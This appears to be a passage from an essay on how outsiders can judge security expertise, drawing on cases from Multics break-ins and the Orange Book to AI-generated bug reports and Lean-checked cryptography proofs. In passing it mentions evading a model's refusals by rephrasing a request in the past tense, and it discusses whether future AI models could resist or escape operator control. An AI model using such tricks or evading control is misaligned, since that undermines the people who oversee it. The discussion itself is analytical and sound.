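A mathematical proof can cover every case, including attacks that nobody has tried. Suppose the bank's programmers prove that the software around the agent never sends a message to an address outside an approved list. If the proof is valid and its assumptions hold, no e-mail, however cleverly worded, can make the software do so.

A proof can't establish anything that wasn't already implicit in its assumptions, as Herley points out, and security proofs always assume something about attackers. They may assume that attackers can't do something, such as solve a certain mathematical problem quickly, in which case the first successful attack reveals the mistake. They may also assume that attackers can do something, such as get hold of a bank's file of stored passwords. If attackers can't actually do this, no observation will ever show it, and the bank will keep paying for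 protection it doesn't need.

A proof of security depends on assumptions about what attackers can't do. Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over a public line, is secure if a particular problem is as hard as mathematicians think. A bank's security proof for an AI agent might assume that nobody else can log in as the agent. If an old password lets anyone do so, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't protect the bank's accounts.

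A novice can't tell a valid written proof from nonsense, which is why Nguyen counts number theory as subtle. A proof checker partly solves this problem. It is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean is probably the best known. Someone who doesn't understand the proof can run the checker and see whether it accepts. But they can't tell whether the formal statement means the same as the English sentence in the press release. Comparing the two usually takes an expert.

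### Who can check what, and when

The table applies these distinctions to five claims that officials and firms are likely to hear.

| Claim | Who can check it | When | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This exploit works" | Anyone who can watch it run on a genuine copy of the system | Within minutes or days | How much harm it could do, and whether there are other flaws |
| "This proof is valid" | Anyone with a proof checker, if the proof is in formal language; otherwise specialists | Within hours by machine; perhaps months by hand | Whether the assumptions and definitions fit the real system |
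| "This defence will hold" | Anyone can see it fail, but nobody can see that it will always hold | On any day from now on | Whether a better attacker will turn up tomorrow |
| "AI drives most attacks" | Any careful reader can check the definitions and the arithmetic; only investigators can check what the attackers used | After the attacks, if evidence survives | How much use of AI makes an attack "AI-driven" |
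| "A future model will resist its operators" | Nobody yet | When the model exists, and perhaps not even then | Whether a model that obeys in tests will obey elsewhere |

Many claims would be easier for a non-expert to check if people stated them differently. "A future model will resist its operators" has no date, so events could confirm it but never refute it, while events could refute "No model ever will" but never confirm it. An outsider can score a claim that names a model, a test and a year.

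### The 80% ransomware figure

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from April, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) said that AI was driving 80% of ransomware attacks and urged organisations to adopt AI-powered defences. Two of the four authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. In September, Sivesind (2025) repeated the figure in the trade press, in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, and assured readers that it wasn't theoretical.

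According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, security researcher Kevin Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense without proof. Fellow researcher Marcus Hutchins, best known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, mocked the methods. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper, and Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* said a revised version was coming.

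A novice couldn't have judged Beaumont's verdict, but could have found a lot wrong with the paper with a calculator. Siegel and colleagues counted 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to criminal groups that used AI. The 2,272 is the total for eight named groups, including 815 attacks by LockBit and 548 by RansomHub. So once they had decided that LockBit used AI, they counted every LockBit attack. If a member of the gang had once asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, this method would have attributed all 815 attacks to AI.

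The paper's total of 2,811 attacks, which it presents as all those recorded in 2023 and 2024, seems to include only attacks by ten groups in 2024. A later table gives yearly figures for ten "AI associated" groups, the same eight plus Play and Medusa, and their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. If the total covers only those groups, the 80% is just the share of their attacks that eight of them carried out, and counting all ten would have given 100%. In that case, the 80% is not evidence about ransomware in general.

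The paper's evidence about the groups was also easy to look up. For four of the eight, it cites advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and lists them only as overviews of each group. For Akira, it cites a web page whose title says the group was poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which was after the attacks the paper counted. It also calls WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, examples of AI-powered attacks. Both spread by themselves, but computer worms already did that in the 1980s.

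An outsider still couldn't have discovered how much AI the gangs used, because that takes access to their tools or messages, and even investigators may find only traces. The paper's failure doesn't show that the true share was small, either. Its method would have produced 80.83% whether AI had played a part in 5% of attacks or 60%. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is 1, so a reader should go back to whatever they believed before reading the paper.

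The paper had MIT's name on it and stood for at least five months, although anyone could have found the problem with the total by adding up ten numbers. Readers may have assumed that someone else had checked the addition.

### The reports to curl

It can take an expert to spot a false vulnerability report, even though such reports should be among the easiest claims to check because they can include an exploit. The curl project used to pay rewards, called bug bounties, for valid reports. In 2025 people increasingly sent it reports that language models had made up, and for a while these nearly overwhelmed its maintainers. Hackaday's *The cURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due to AI Slop* (2026) describes intimidating vulnerabilities and seemingly clear exploits that turned out to be nothing when a knowledgeable developer examined them. Finding out that a report was false took a person far longer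 than the seconds a model took to produce it.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, first tried to screen the people who sent the reports. According to LWN, a news site that covers free software, he added a form asking whether they had used AI. A handful of people admitted it, and after that hardly anyone did. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. He also tried shaming them in public, which helped somewhat. The project stopped offering the bounty as of February 1, 2026.

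Then the reports got much better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April the false ones were no longer a problem. About 15% or 16% of reports described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood, and many of the others described an ordinary bug. Almost all the reports involved AI, and they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that the project now got more than one a day. At that rate, 15% of reports would be more than fifty vulnerabilities a year, which is roughly in line with Stenberg's own guess of close to fifty for 2026.

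Stenberg mainly credits better tools for the improvement in reports, rather than curl's decision to stop paying for them. In etn.se's *New problem*, he says that HackerOne, the platform that receives curl's reports, had done basically nothing new that could explain the change, and that countless other projects had seen it too. He had asked around and heard the same from people at Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, among others. Curl's decision about its own bounty can hardly explain an improvement at Firefox, though an informal poll is weak evidence.

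A stranger can now convince a project's maintainers that a flaw is real by sending a reproducer, a script that triggers the flaw when the maintainers run it. Stenberg's blog has a guide for people who report vulnerabilities. Most of them have never dealt with the project before, and many use pseudonyms. The maintainers don't know their age, experience or employer, and Stenberg says none of this matters. He does ask for a human to write the report's first paragraph, because someone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences hasn't understood it.

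In September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. She included everything needed to reproduce the attack, and curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours. It was one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time, though Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought an attack would rarely succeed outside the laboratory.

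A reproducer shows that something goes wrong, but deciding whether it is a vulnerability takes judgment. On November 5, curl received a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that looks for flaws in open-source software. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining claim was backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

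Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but 40 (89%) were not vulnerabilities. An outsider who heard only one of these figures could think the scanner was superb or hopeless, depending on which one it was. Stenberg thinks the reports were of high quality but used the word "vulnerability" much too readily, a problem he says human reporters also have. To tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, you have to know what curl's documentation already warns about and how people actually use the program. Many of the flaws that AI models find depend on strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use.

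The maintainers' own judgment can also be questioned. They had recently raised their standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% confirmed in November isn't strictly comparable with the 15% or 16% in spring. They are also exhausted, and each vulnerability they confirm means more work, which gives them a reason to reject reports. Two safeguards offer some protection. Since October 26 the project has handled all but the more serious reports in public, where anyone can dispute a verdict, and a reporter can appeal to the international programme that catalogues vulnerabilities. Stenberg says that made-up reports have practically disappeared since the spring, but good ones keep coming, and he doesn't expect them to slow for several months.

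### What Lean settled about lattice cryptography

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. This encryption relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and cryptographers designed it to withstand quantum computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that one paper described a new attack, that the other three supported the security of some lattice systems, and that the software Lean had checked the proofs.

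Very few people can follow mathematics of this kind. Without Lean, everyone else would have had to wait for those few to check the proofs. Lean verified that the theorems follow from their definitions and assumptions, regardless of whether the author was a person or a language model, or whether Anthropic had an interest in the result.

The main theorem concerns a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. This means that, as the problem gets bigger, the number of steps grows more slowly than exponentially, though it may still grow faster than any fixed power of the size. That sounds like very bad news for lattice encryption. But a growth rate doesn't tell you how long an attack takes on a key of a particular size. Take two invented attacks on a problem of size *n*:

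- slow-growing attack: 2^((log₂ *n*)³) steps
- exponential attack: 2^*n* steps

The slow-growing attack takes 2^((log₂ *n*)^3) steps, and the exponential one takes 2^*n*. When *n* is 256, log₂ *n* is 8, so the slow-growing attack takes 2^512 steps and the exponential one only 2^256. When *n* is 1,024, the exponents are nearly equal, at 1,000 and 1,024. When *n* is 4,096, the slow-growing attack takes far fewer steps, 2^1,728 against 2^4,096, but no computer could ever finish either. An attack proven to be quasi-polynomial may therefore be useless against every key that anyone uses or, with a different formula, devastating.

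In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, worked out which of these was closer to the truth. It found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards that rely on lattices. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue their move to quantum-resistant encryption. On December 3 NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

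A non-expert can't compare the lattice problems in the theorem with the ones the standards depend on, or estimate how much computation the attack would need at the key sizes in use, and a verdict like the panel's requires both. But the papers are public, so any cryptographer who thinks the panel has made a mistake can try to show it, and a working attack on the standards would publicly refute the panel. NIST's confidence is slightly weaker evidence than the same words from a critic would be, because NIST issued the standards it was defending.

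The panel's expectation that the attack will improve is a forecast, and without a date it can't be proved wrong. The advice to continue the move is also a judgment. It can be sound even if the new standards are breakable, as long as they are a better bet than the older encryption they replace, much of which a large enough quantum computer could break. How good a bet they are depends on when somebody builds such a machine and how far the new attack has advanced by then, and Lean can't check either.

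## How did early computer security find out whom to trust?

Computer security had untested experts about fifty years before AI security did. In the 1960s, computers began to serve many people at once through separate terminals, an arrangement called time-sharing. The US military wanted to keep classified files on these machines, sometimes while people without security clearance were using them too. Nobody had a track record of judging correctly whether this was safe, because hardly anyone had tried it.

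### Two panels with some of the same members

In October 1967 the Defense Department formed a task force under Willis Ware, a senior computer scientist at the Rand Corporation. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that existing technology could protect secrets in a closed system, where every user had a clearance and every terminal was in a guarded place, but not in an open one. For any particular system, the members recommended relying on the "best judgment" of a team of specialists, so officials still had to find experts they could trust. The task force also wanted the department to appoint somebody to certify systems, but warned that this would be hard to do quickly because certification was new.

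Few outsiders could check the task force's reasoning, because its report was classified. The task force admitted that everything in it could be found in a well-stocked technical library, but classified it because the involvement of government agencies would make it look like official policy. Ware recalled in a note on *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (2000) that the report stayed classified for nine years.

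Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a new doctorate from MIT, told MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, that Ware's panel had offered almost no solutions. According to Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, who draws on the historian Jeffrey Yost's interview with Schell, a colonel pressed Schell to get "expert opinion" behind his plans. Schell therefore set up a second panel in 1972, led by the consultant James Anderson and the professor Ted Glaser. Both had served on the first panel, and the two panels shared other members. By Goldman's reasoning about gurus and followers, agreement between them was much weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups. Members from the intelligence agencies brought real expertise, but Lipner says they were also there to give the results an implied endorsement.

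The panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost the Air Force $100 million a year, and it proposed an $8 million research programme. If both figures were right and the research worked, the programme would pay for itself in about a month. In the letter that opens Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the members urged the Air Force to start without delay. Some members had a stake in the recommendation, because the Air Force was already funding research at their institutions, including Glaser's Case Western Reserve University and Lipner's MITRE Corporation. That doesn't show they were wrong, since almost everyone who understood the problem hoped to work on it.

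### Breaking into Multics

The panel also had evidence that didn't depend on anybody's reputation. "Tiger teams", the red teams of their day, had been attacking the military's computers. Serious attempts always seemed to succeed, even where the owners had spent millions on repairs. This was strong evidence against any claim that an existing system was secure. But it didn't help in choosing between systems, because a break-in can't distinguish good systems from bad ones if both are equally likely to be broken into. And if mediocre teams always get in too, a break-in doesn't identify a good team.

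The best-documented attack was on Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT and its partners had designed with security as a main goal. The Air Force offered Honeywell, which sold Multics, a project to make it more secure, but Honeywell declined because it thought the system was already secure enough. Karger and Schell explain in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that they attacked the system to provide evidence that it wasn't.

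Paul Karger, an Air Force lieutenant, and Schell attacked MIT's Multics using computer time that the Air Force had bought, as other customers could. They practised on a second Multics at an Air Force laboratory, so that a crash wouldn't reveal what they were doing. Their report, *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), describes flaws in the hardware, the software and the procedures for running the system. They found one flaw in half an hour and confirmed it in two more. The attacks took at most about 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time, and more than half of those hours went into making the attacks convenient to use. Karger and Schell thought that a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of Multics could have done the same. This may slightly understate the skill needed, since both of them had helped to develop Multics at MIT.

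Karger and Schell also tested whether anyone would notice sabotage. They hid a trap door, a secret way in, that opened only for someone who supplied a particular string of 72 bits. An inspector trying a million strings a second would need about 75 million years, on average, to find the right one. Honeywell removed the trap door after Karger and Schell briefed the company. But the two had also planted another, in a harmless form, and Honeywell distributed it to the Pentagon with the rest of the software.

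Karger and Schell hinted at this second trap door in their report. They say that nobody found it until about a year later, when an audit at General Motors turned up an odd error message. But former Multics developers write on their website, Multicians, that nobody ever discovered a back door in that version of the system. Honeywell issued a press release saying that it had fixed all the problems and that the Air Force now "certified" Multics, which Karger and Schell call false. A Phoenix newspaper printed the release, and its readers had little way to tell whether it was true.

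In their 1974 report, Karger and Schell called Multics insecure but significantly better than its competitors. They based the comparison on design, because Multics kept its security functions where a reviewer could find them, while other systems scattered them throughout the code. The break-ins demonstrated that Multics was insecure, but they couldn't show that it was better, since tiger teams got into everything. Readers therefore had to take the ranking largely on trust.

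They complained that the managers of other penetrated systems usually suppressed the details, which did nothing to stop a skilled spy and slowed the search for a solution. They delayed their own report until somebody had repaired the flaws it described. Meanwhile, the developers shared information about flaws privately. In February 1974, Jerome Saltzer of MIT sent 19 people *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which covered every flaw that he or a colleague had verified and MIT hadn't yet fixed. Those 19 people had a far better basis for judging Multics than its customers did.

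### The search for proof

A tiger team that failed to break in might have lacked imagination, so Schell wanted to stop playing what he called a "game of wits" with attackers. He proposed a security kernel, a core program that would check every request for data. If the kernel was small enough, specialists could prove that it followed a mathematical model of security.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE wrote the best-known model, which has two main rules. A program may not read files above its clearance, and a program that is reading secret files may not write to less secret ones. The second rule guards against Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while quietly copying secrets to a file that anyone can read. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system that starts out secure and follows the rules at every step stays secure. By 1979 Schell was telling Air Force readers that a kernel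 designed this way was "penetration-proof", even against attacks that its designers had never considered.

But real computers didn't fit the rules very well. A program that runs a shared printer has to handle both secret and public documents, so designers had to exempt it from the second rule and trust it. Programs could also leak secrets without writing anything. Suppose the computer doesn't let anyone change a file while somebody else is reading it. A hostile program that knows a secret can open a public file for reading to signal a 1 and leave it alone to signal a 0. An accomplice without clearance receives the message by repeatedly trying to change the file. Specialists found they could slow these "covert channels" down but couldn't get rid of them all.

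In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary System Z, which responds to any request by reducing every user and file to the lowest level of secrecy. He argued that it would be secure under Bell and LaPadula's theorem. MacKenzie and Pottinger say it is controversial whether this refutes the Bell-LaPadula model.

Proofs were also very slow to write. On one of the few completed projects, highly trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such people worldwide. The computer company DEC later wrote a kernel of almost 50,000 statements. At that speed, one specialist working 250 days a year would have needed 33 to 100 years to verify it. SRI, a research institute, began work on a "Provably Secure Operating System" in 1973, but by 1980 its designers were suggesting that the P might stand for "potentially".

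Officials settled for proof that a system's design matched the security model, without proof that the code matched the design. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had written a leading theorem-proving program, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of SRI thought it was sensible. He said that proving the code was pointless if the design was wrong, and that by the time anybody had proved a whole system, its maker would be several versions ahead. Officials who had turned to proof to avoid choosing between experts therefore still had to decide which experts on proof to trust.

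### The Orange Book

In 1983 the Defense Department published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, and issued the definitive version in 1985. Government evaluators would examine and grade commercial products so that buyers who knew nothing about kernels could compare grades. The lowest class, D, meant little or no protection. The table gives the other classes, with the number of evaluations Lipner lists for each. Some products went through more than one evaluation.

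| Class | What the product needed | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can decide who sees their files | 1 |
| C2 | The same, plus a log of users' actions and no leftover data from deleted files | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on files, with rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A clearly defined formal model of security | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
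| A1 | A demonstration that the design fits the model, using approved proof software | 4 |

The planners expected manufacturers to start at C2 and work upwards. They called B1 "training wheels". But 61 of the 76 evaluations were at B1 or below.

Evaluators and manufacturers soon disagreed about what the book meant. An early draft had named real systems as examples for each class, but the final version left them out. IBM's security product RACF, which the draft had listed as an example of C2, received only a C1. Lipner thinks IBM should have expected that, because RACF lacked a feature the book required. The two sides argued in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries over 15 years. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". By that definition, only an evaluator can say whether an evaluation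 is correct, which makes the subject close to being one of Nguyen's cognitive islands.

The high grades cost too much and took too long. Work on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, began in 1984, and it got its A1 in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to reach A1, but the company sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. DEC conceived its kernel in 1981 but didn't begin full outside testing until late 1989, when the computer it ran on was nearly obsolete. The kernel also couldn't use Ethernet, which was common by then. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled it. Government buyers kept asking for high security, then waiving the requirement to buy something newer and cheaper. The small market pushed prices up, which drove away more buyers. Even a C2 could mean less than it seemed. In 1996, Windows NT's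 C2 applied only if the computer wasn't on a network and its floppy drives were disabled.

A grade is useful to a novice only if products with better grades are harder to break into. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and Lipner reports that evaluated products did no better under attack than the rest. If so, a certificate was almost no evidence that a product was secure (a likelihood ratio of about 1). In 2014 the American body that had taken over the evaluations decided that broad examinations of operating systems weren't worth what they cost. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, though it may have pushed manufacturers to add basic access controls. He reviewed the book before publication, so he is partly criticizing himself, but he also has an interest in justifying the cancellation of a product.

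Attempts to quantify risk had a similar history. Rebecca Slayton's *Measuring Risk* (2015) describes American regulators in the 1970s and 1980s who valued risk analysis because they associated it with objectivity and control, while many practitioners doubted the results. Slayton thinks the analysis was most useful for what an organisation learned while doing it. But an organisation could easily fill in the forms without learning anything.

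### Cryptography opens up

According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the National Security Agency (NSA) traditionally decided what encryption the government needed, told manufacturers exactly what to build and kept the designs secret. By the 1970s banks needed encryption too. The National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked the public for designs in 1973 and again in 1974. It chose one from IBM, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

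Anyone could read the DES design, but the reasons behind it were secret, and the NSA had advised on it. Critics worried mainly that the NSA might have planted a weakness in the tables that DES uses to scramble data, and that 56-bit keys were too short, since there are only about 72 quadrillion of them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. The government's experts replied that the keys were long enough.

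The critics turned out to be wrong about the tables. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new way of attacking ciphers, and DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed in 1994 that the designers had known about the method twenty years earlier, had strengthened the tables against it, and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA. But the critics were right about the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. Anyone who completely trusted or completely distrusted the NSA in 1977 would have been wrong about either the tables or the keys, and could not have known for more than a decade.

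NIST held a public contest to choose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It announced the plan in January 1997, asked for comments on the rules, and called for entries that September. Entrants had to publish their designs, explain their choices, support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and give up royalties if they won. NIST would judge security first, then cost (including speed and memory), then qualities such as simplicity and flexibility. It accepted 15 entries in August 1998. After a year of public analysis, it cut them to five, and in October 2000 it picked Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST published the standard in November 2001.

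In a contest to choose a cipher to protect the American government's data, the entrants attacked each other's ciphers. Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company, presented its entry, Magenta, at the first conference, and cryptographers in the audience found weaknesses in it before the conference ended. Rivals had good reason to look hard for flaws. They had as much reason to exaggerate them, but other specialists could check whether a published attack worked. An entry's survival was therefore better evidence of its security than its designers' reputation, and this helped two Belgians win.

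Still, nobody broke any of the five finalists, so NIST couldn't rank them by successful attacks, just as no one could rank the computers of 1972 that way. NIST thought that three of the other finalists had a larger safety margin than Rijndael, but it preferred Rijndael's combination of adequate security and speed. The contest also missed a weakness in how ordinary processors ran Rijndael, though the cipher itself held up. NIST's final report said that looking up values in a table, as Rijndael does, wasn't vulnerable to attacks that measure how long a computer takes, but in 2005 Daniel Bernstein and others showed that it was.

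### Hackers without credentials

In 1996 Richard Pethia, who managed the CERT Coordination Center, testified to a Senate subcommittee about internet security. The center, based at a software institute in Pittsburgh, handled reports of attacks and flaws. Two years later, seven members of a Boston hacker group called L0pht testified to senators under names like Mudge, Kingpin and Space Rogue. *A disaster foretold*, a 2015 newspaper account, reports that Mudge said any of the seven could take down the internet with 30 minutes of work at a keyboard. The senators nodded gravely, and Fred Thompson said they would have to do something about it, but not much happened.

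The senators had no good way to judge that claim, and nobody could responsibly test it. But they could have checked L0pht's other work. The group published flaws in well-known products and had written a program that any administrator could run on their own network to recover weak Windows passwords. This work was good evidence that L0pht could find flaws, but weaker evidence for the claim, which depended on how thousands of networks across the internet would react.

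In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman argue that hackers of the 1990s became respectable by publishing the vulnerabilities they found and by working on their image through publicity stunts, friendly journalists and the terms "black hat" and "white hat". Only the published vulnerabilities tell a novice much about skill. But the effects of publishing and publicity are hard to separate, since the Senate invited L0pht partly because people had heard of it. In a blog post about the report, also titled *Wearing Many Hats*, Shostack says that he was present for much of this history and that Goerzen and Coleman captured it well.

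Publishing flaws was controversial. CERT usually kept a vulnerability quiet until the manufacturer had a fix, and some manufacturers took a long time. From 1993, people could post the details publicly on a mailing list called Bugtraq. Its supporters said this forced manufacturers to act, and Coleman and Goerzen agree in *Anti Security* that hackers shamed manufacturers into fixing bugs. Bugtraq also gave unknown people a public record that any reader could check by trying out what they had posted.

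Criminals could use published exploit code too. In 2002 David Litchfield, a British researcher, published code showing how to exploit a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Somebody used it as a model for Slammer, a worm that infected about 75,000 computers in January 2003, most of them within ten minutes. Both sides of the debate over publishing flaws could cite the case. Without Litchfield's code the worm might have come later or not at all, but Microsoft had released a fix six months before the attack, and the owners of the infected computers hadn't installed it. CERT had already moved towards a compromise in 2000, when it said it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a fix existed.

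Bug bounties offered another way to judge strangers by their results. An early software company had advertised a reward for bugs, but Fisher reports in *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* that few others did the same before Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, offered cash and merchandise in 1995. Katie Moussouris, who later helped other organisations set up bounties, told Lawfare that Netscape's was the only one of note until Google's in 2010. According to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money*, the standard prize stayed at about $500 until then. Google offered $1,337, Mozilla raised its prize to $3,000, and Google responded with $31,337.

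An unclaimed bounty is stronger evidence of security when the bounty is larger. Karger and Schell's easiest flaw took them two and a half hours, so a $500 bounty would have paid them $200 an hour for it. The same bounty would have paid less than $2 an hour for all 257 hours of their work. An unclaimed $500 bounty was therefore some evidence that a product had no easy flaws, but almost no evidence about hard ones.

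As hackers became respectable, they faced conflicts of interest. In 2000 L0pht joined @stake, a security consultancy with large corporate clients. ;login: (2003), a magazine for system administrators, reported that @stake's chief technology officer, Dan Geer, lost his job in September 2003, just after he and six other specialists published a paper criticising Microsoft's dominance. Microsoft was one of @stake's largest clients. Customers who had trusted the hackers because they embarrassed manufacturers now had to consider who was paying them.

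### Bad advice about passwords

In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote password guidance for federal agencies, and NIST published it the next year. Companies and governments around the world came to require passwords with capitals, digits and symbols, and to make people change them every few months. Few people outside the field had reason to doubt the guidance, since it came from the government's standards agency.

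The guidance had little evidence behind it. Burr told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he had asked NIST's computer administrators to let him study real passwords, and they had refused. He relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s. The guidance used a rule of thumb to estimate how hard a password was to guess, in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses. The first character counted for 4 bits and the next seven for 2 each, so an eight-character password scored 18. Requiring capitals and symbols added 6 more, as if it made guessing 64 times as hard. By that rule "P@ssw0rd" scored 24 bits, or nearly 17 million guesses, although any competent attacker would try it almost immediately.

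Better evidence came after a hacker stole 32 million passwords in 2009 from RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks, and they ended up on the internet. Matt Weir and colleagues used them in 2010 to test NIST's rule of thumb, and found that it did not predict well how passwords resisted guessing. The same year, researchers at the University of North Carolina studied old accounts whose owners had had to change their passwords regularly. For 17% of these accounts, knowing an old password let the researchers guess the next one in five tries or fewer, because people made small changes such as turning a 1 into a 2.

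NIST reversed its advice in 2017. It told organisations to stop demanding particular mixtures of characters, to stop making people change passwords without a reason, and to reject passwords that were common or had leaked. Burr, by then retired, said he regretted much of what he had done.

But he had not invented the opinion. In 1997, MacKenzie and Pottinger described a university computer whose passwords had four letters, could be English words, and never had to be changed. They wrote that security specialists would scorn all three features. The specialists were right about the first two but wrong about the third, and an official who asked ten of them about it would probably have heard the same wrong answer ten times. An administrator who forced people to change their passwords could see that they complied, but not whether the changes prevented any break-ins. As with Herley's unnecessary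 rules, the experts had little chance to discover the mistake from experience.

### How far this helps with AI

Some of this transfers easily to AI security. The bank could copy the AES contest by asking Ann's and Ben's firms to each propose a way to protect its e-mail agent and paying them to attack each other's proposals, so it wouldn't have to trust either firm's reputation.

Time is a bigger problem. The AES contest took almost five years from the announcement to the standard, and the cipher was still needed when it ended. If the bank studied an agent for five years, its results would be thorough, but the model would no longer be on sale. DEC's kernel had the same problem in the 1980s, even though computers changed much more slowly then than AI models do now. A shorter contest is possible, but surviving a week of attacks is much weaker evidence than surviving several years.

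The case for publishing flaws immediately is also weaker for AI models than it was for ordinary software, because a published trick may stay useful to criminals for longer, in one variation or another. A computer with Microsoft's fix for the flaw that Slammer used was safe from the worm, but a model trained to refuse a harmful request may still comply when the request is rephrased in the past tense. If developers share such tricks only among themselves, however, outsiders are in the same position as the Multics customers who never saw Saltzer's list.

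The Orange Book's highest grade required a precise statement of what the system must never do. A bank can write such a statement for the software around its AI agent, such as a list of approved addresses. Nobody has written one that specifies how the bank would want the model itself to act in every conversation, so there is no complete standard to prove the model meets. Bell and LaPadula had a much simpler aim, keeping secrets from people without clearance, and secrets could still leak through covert channels despite their rules.

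The early disputes that people settled were ones where it was easy to show that someone was wrong. Karger and Schell broke into Multics without harming anyone, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a DES key set as a challenge. People who disagree about whether a future AI system would escape its operators' control cannot safely test the whole event. They are closer to the position of the senators who heard Mudge say in 1998 that his group could make the internet unusable in 30 minutes, a claim nobody has yet found a safe way to check.

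## What does a forecasting record say about a person's judgment?

The senators who heard Mudge couldn't test his claim about the internet, but they could have asked him for predictions with dates attached and counted how many came true. Goldman thinks such a record may be the best evidence a novice can get. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades collecting such records. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which raised the question of what the word "expert" meant.

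### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If Ann says "70%" about many events and about 70% of them happen, she is well calibrated. Nobody can judge her calibration from one forecast, because an event she gives a 70% chance may not happen even if 70% is the right probability.

Calibration alone isn't worth much. Suppose that half of 100 possible events will happen. Somebody who says "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated and gives you no idea which ones to prepare for. Somebody who says "90%" about 50 of them and "10%" about the rest can be just as well calibrated and is far more useful. The Brier score takes account of both qualities:

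Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1. A forecaster who says "50%" every time scores 0.25, while the more useful forecaster scores 0.09.

Say the bank asks Ann and Ben three questions in January.

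| Question | Outcome | Ann | Ann's score | Ben | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the agent's developer release a new model by June? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Will the bank's main rival start using an agent by June? | No | 60% | 0.36 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Will a regulator fine any bank over an AI agent this year? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.137 | | 0.167 |

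Ann wins by 0.03. But if the developer had released its model in July instead of June, she would have scored 0.403 and Ben 0.300, and the bank would have thought Ben was the better forecaster.

The Brier score gives people a reason to be honest. If Ann thinks an event is 70% likely, she can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and a worse score, 0.30, for claiming to be certain. But scores are comparable only if people answer the same questions, since anyone can do well by choosing easy ones. The score also differs very little between small probabilities, even when the difference might matter a great deal to a regulator. If Ann puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and Ben puts it at 1%, and it doesn't happen, their scores differ by about 0.0001.

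### How long a record has to be

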